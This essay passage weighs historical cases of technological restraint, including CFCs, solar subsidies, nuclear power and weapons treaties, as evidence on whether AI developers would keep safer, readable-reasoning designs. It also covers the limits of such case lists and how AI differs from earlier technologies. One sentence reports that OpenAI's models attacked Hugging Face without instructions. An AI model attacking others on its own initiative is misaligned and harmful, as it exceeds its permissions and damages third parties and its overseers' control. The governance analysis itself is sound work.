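The two groups in the second row are exotic nuclear and space weapons, where treaty commitments also mattered, and nuclear-powered aircraft, which were also expensive. Military weather control brings the total to three because treaties ended it. Maas gives no reason for several of the groups, so a fuller history could change these numbers.

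Maas doesn't present any of the ten cases as a switch to a safer design that did the same job. They are therefore better evidence about whether people can forgo a technology than about whether AI developers would keep using a safer design.

### Temptations that people resisted

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. Its researchers look for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then answer a standard set of questions about the promising ones, including how much value people gave up.

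AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives results for three cases and lists CFCs and genetically modified crops among plausible cases the group has not investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
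| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents and local opposition led to political decisions against it |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards had more to lose by approving a harmful trial than by blocking a useful one |

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have particular influence early on. Few published on cooling the planet with reflective particles until Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo in 2006. Two years later, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

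Korzekwa also finds that limiting the use of a technology can slow its improvement. Nuclear plants in the United States and France got cheaper with experience until about 1970, then got more expensive. If AI worked the same way, keeping unreadable designs out of products would slow their development. But Korzekwa is very unsure that AI does work this way, because a developer may be able to improve a dangerous system without releasing it widely.

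The biggest doubt about these cases is whether those who held back would have gained much by going ahead. Society would have gained enormously from having vaccines two months earlier, but Pfizer might have earned little more. Korzekwa therefore can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI companies expect to collect much of the value of their models, so these cases probably make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

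### Has a safer but less competitive design ever won?

In 2025, people on the forum LessWrong discussed whether researchers should develop a safer kind of AI that the leading companies could switch to. One sceptic asked for a historical example of a technology that people deliberately developed to avoid a public harm, that worked on a different principle from the harmful technology, and that replaced it despite being slightly less competitive. The sceptic thought it usually worked better to reduce the harm directly, add safeguards or restrict the harmful technology.

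Plastic billiard balls would not qualify. They spared elephants, but the sceptic argued that they won because plastic was much cheaper than ivory.

Several people replied to the sceptic that governments routinely make products safer and less competitive. This is true, but most safety rules change a product without replacing it, and the sceptic had already listed safeguards and regulation as alternatives to developing a new technology. Another reply gave explosives as an example. Early chemists had few to choose from, and armies sometimes accepted unstable ones. As chemistry advanced, chemists found explosives that were both stable and powerful. That is a reason to keep looking for safer designs, but it doesn't show that anyone would choose a safer design that continued to perform worse.

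The replacement of CFCs is a closer precedent, because the substitutes cost more and still took over. A sceptic could reject this example too, because refrigerators with the new gas still worked on the same principle. But ordinary and looped transformers are also closely related, so a change of refrigerant may be a better comparison for readable reasoning than a new source of energy.

Most of the argument was about solar power. A supporter pointed out that renewables, including hydroelectric dams, had reached about 40 percent in the European Union. The sceptic replied that this was a share of Europe's electricity, and that solar supplied only about 2 percent of the world's energy. The sceptic also thought subsidies had probably mattered less than general technical progress and market forces.

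### What made solar power cheap

Studies of solar costs have found a larger role for policy than the sceptic did. MIT News reports an analysis by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, who found that government policies to expand the market were critical to lowering costs. The most important improvement to the panels themselves was that they turned more of the sunlight into electricity. These findings are compatible because a growing market gives manufacturers a reason to improve their panels and build larger factories.

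*The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, attributes the fall in solar prices during the 2010s to China's rise as a manufacturer, aided by subsidies. China's share of world solar cell production grew from 14 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2013. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) also attributes that rise partly to industrial policy.

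But safety was only one motive for developing solar power. Sandberg suggests that people first worked on it because fossil fuels would run out, and that pollution and climate change became strong reasons later. Governments may also subsidise solar factories simply because they want a large industry. Solar is a good example of policy helping a cleaner technology to win, but a weaker example of people choosing a technology for safety.

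Solar's small share of world energy is poor evidence that the policy failed, because a 2 percent share that doubled every three years would reach 16 percent in nine years. It matters more for AI that solar's extra cost shrank as production grew, so solar needed less support over time. Readable AI could also come to need less support if research made it as capable and cheap as its rivals, but not if deeper models keep increasing their advantage.

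One person in the LessWrong discussion argued that AI is an easier case because developers know roughly what a training run costs, so a safer project would mainly need to raise that money. But that money would pay for only one generation of models.

### Why a list of cases is weak evidence

Brainstorming tends to produce well-known cases. The Montreal Protocol is famous partly because it worked, while historians may never have written about an agreement that collapsed in its first year. Researchers can reduce this bias by first listing every technology of one kind, such as all the industrial chemicals that scientists found harmful in one decade, and only then checking what happened to each.

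It is also hard to say what caused an outcome. For example, naval orders, subsidies and good early results all favored light-water reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. In one of them, Toby Ord notes that we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that there is only one history of early nuclear weapons, and that its records may be biased.

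People also judge success with hindsight. In 2023 an open letter calling for a pause in AI development said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) calls this premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a lot by building them. The paper appeared in June, and in July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Even without the attack, a good outcome would not prove that the risk had been worth taking, just as getting home safely does not prove that a drunk driver was fit to drive.

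The same paper gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the outcome. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous, but once they have developed it, they may be unable to undo that.

Experts can also disagree about whether restraint did any good. Some opponents of nuclear power would count each cancelled plant as a success, while Korzekwa considers public support for the current nuclear safety rules a grave mistake.

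The most serious gap is that few cases combine a high cost with an international race. Automatic couplers were expensive, but American railroads were not competing with foreign railroads that could go without them. CFC makers competed across borders, but the substitutes cost most customers little. The closest comparisons are weapons, because a country that gives one up could lose a war. Most states that considered nuclear weapons stopped, although Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than legal restrictions to limit their spread. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret.

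### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Researchers disagree about how far these past cases apply to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If so, ordinary regulation of past technologies is a good guide. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns instead that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread to more countries and companies automate their own research. The table lists some other differences, several of them from works in Hatz's review.

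| Difference from some or all earlier technologies | Who stresses it | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns money at each stage of its development | Maas | Harder |
| No single institution controls it | Maas | Harder |
| Demand is immense, because AI could multiply human skills | Sandberg | Harder |
| A data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine | Korzekwa | Harder |
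| A single system might endanger the whole world | Korzekwa | Harder, because nearly complete compliance might not be enough |
| No disaster has united governments as Hiroshima did | Bodini and Chesterman, in Hatz | Harder |
| Training depends on advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain | Sastry and colleagues, in Hatz | Easier |
| Inspectors could check chips, much as they check nuclear materials | Baker, in Hatz | Easier |

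Most of the entries are reasons for pessimism, but counting them is no better than counting cases. Control over chips could outweigh several of the others if the aim were to limit how much training AI companies do. It would help less with keeping AI readable, because an inspector who knows how many chips a company has still doesn't know which architecture runs on them.

Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because a past failure can show negotiators what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An agreement on AI designs could fail for the same reason if it favoured the methods of companies in one country.

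Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, also in Hatz's review, found that countries needed more trust to share complex safety technology than simple devices, because explaining the complex technology could reveal sensitive information. An AI company would face a similar problem if it had to show a foreign rival its architecture to prove that its model still reasoned in readable text.
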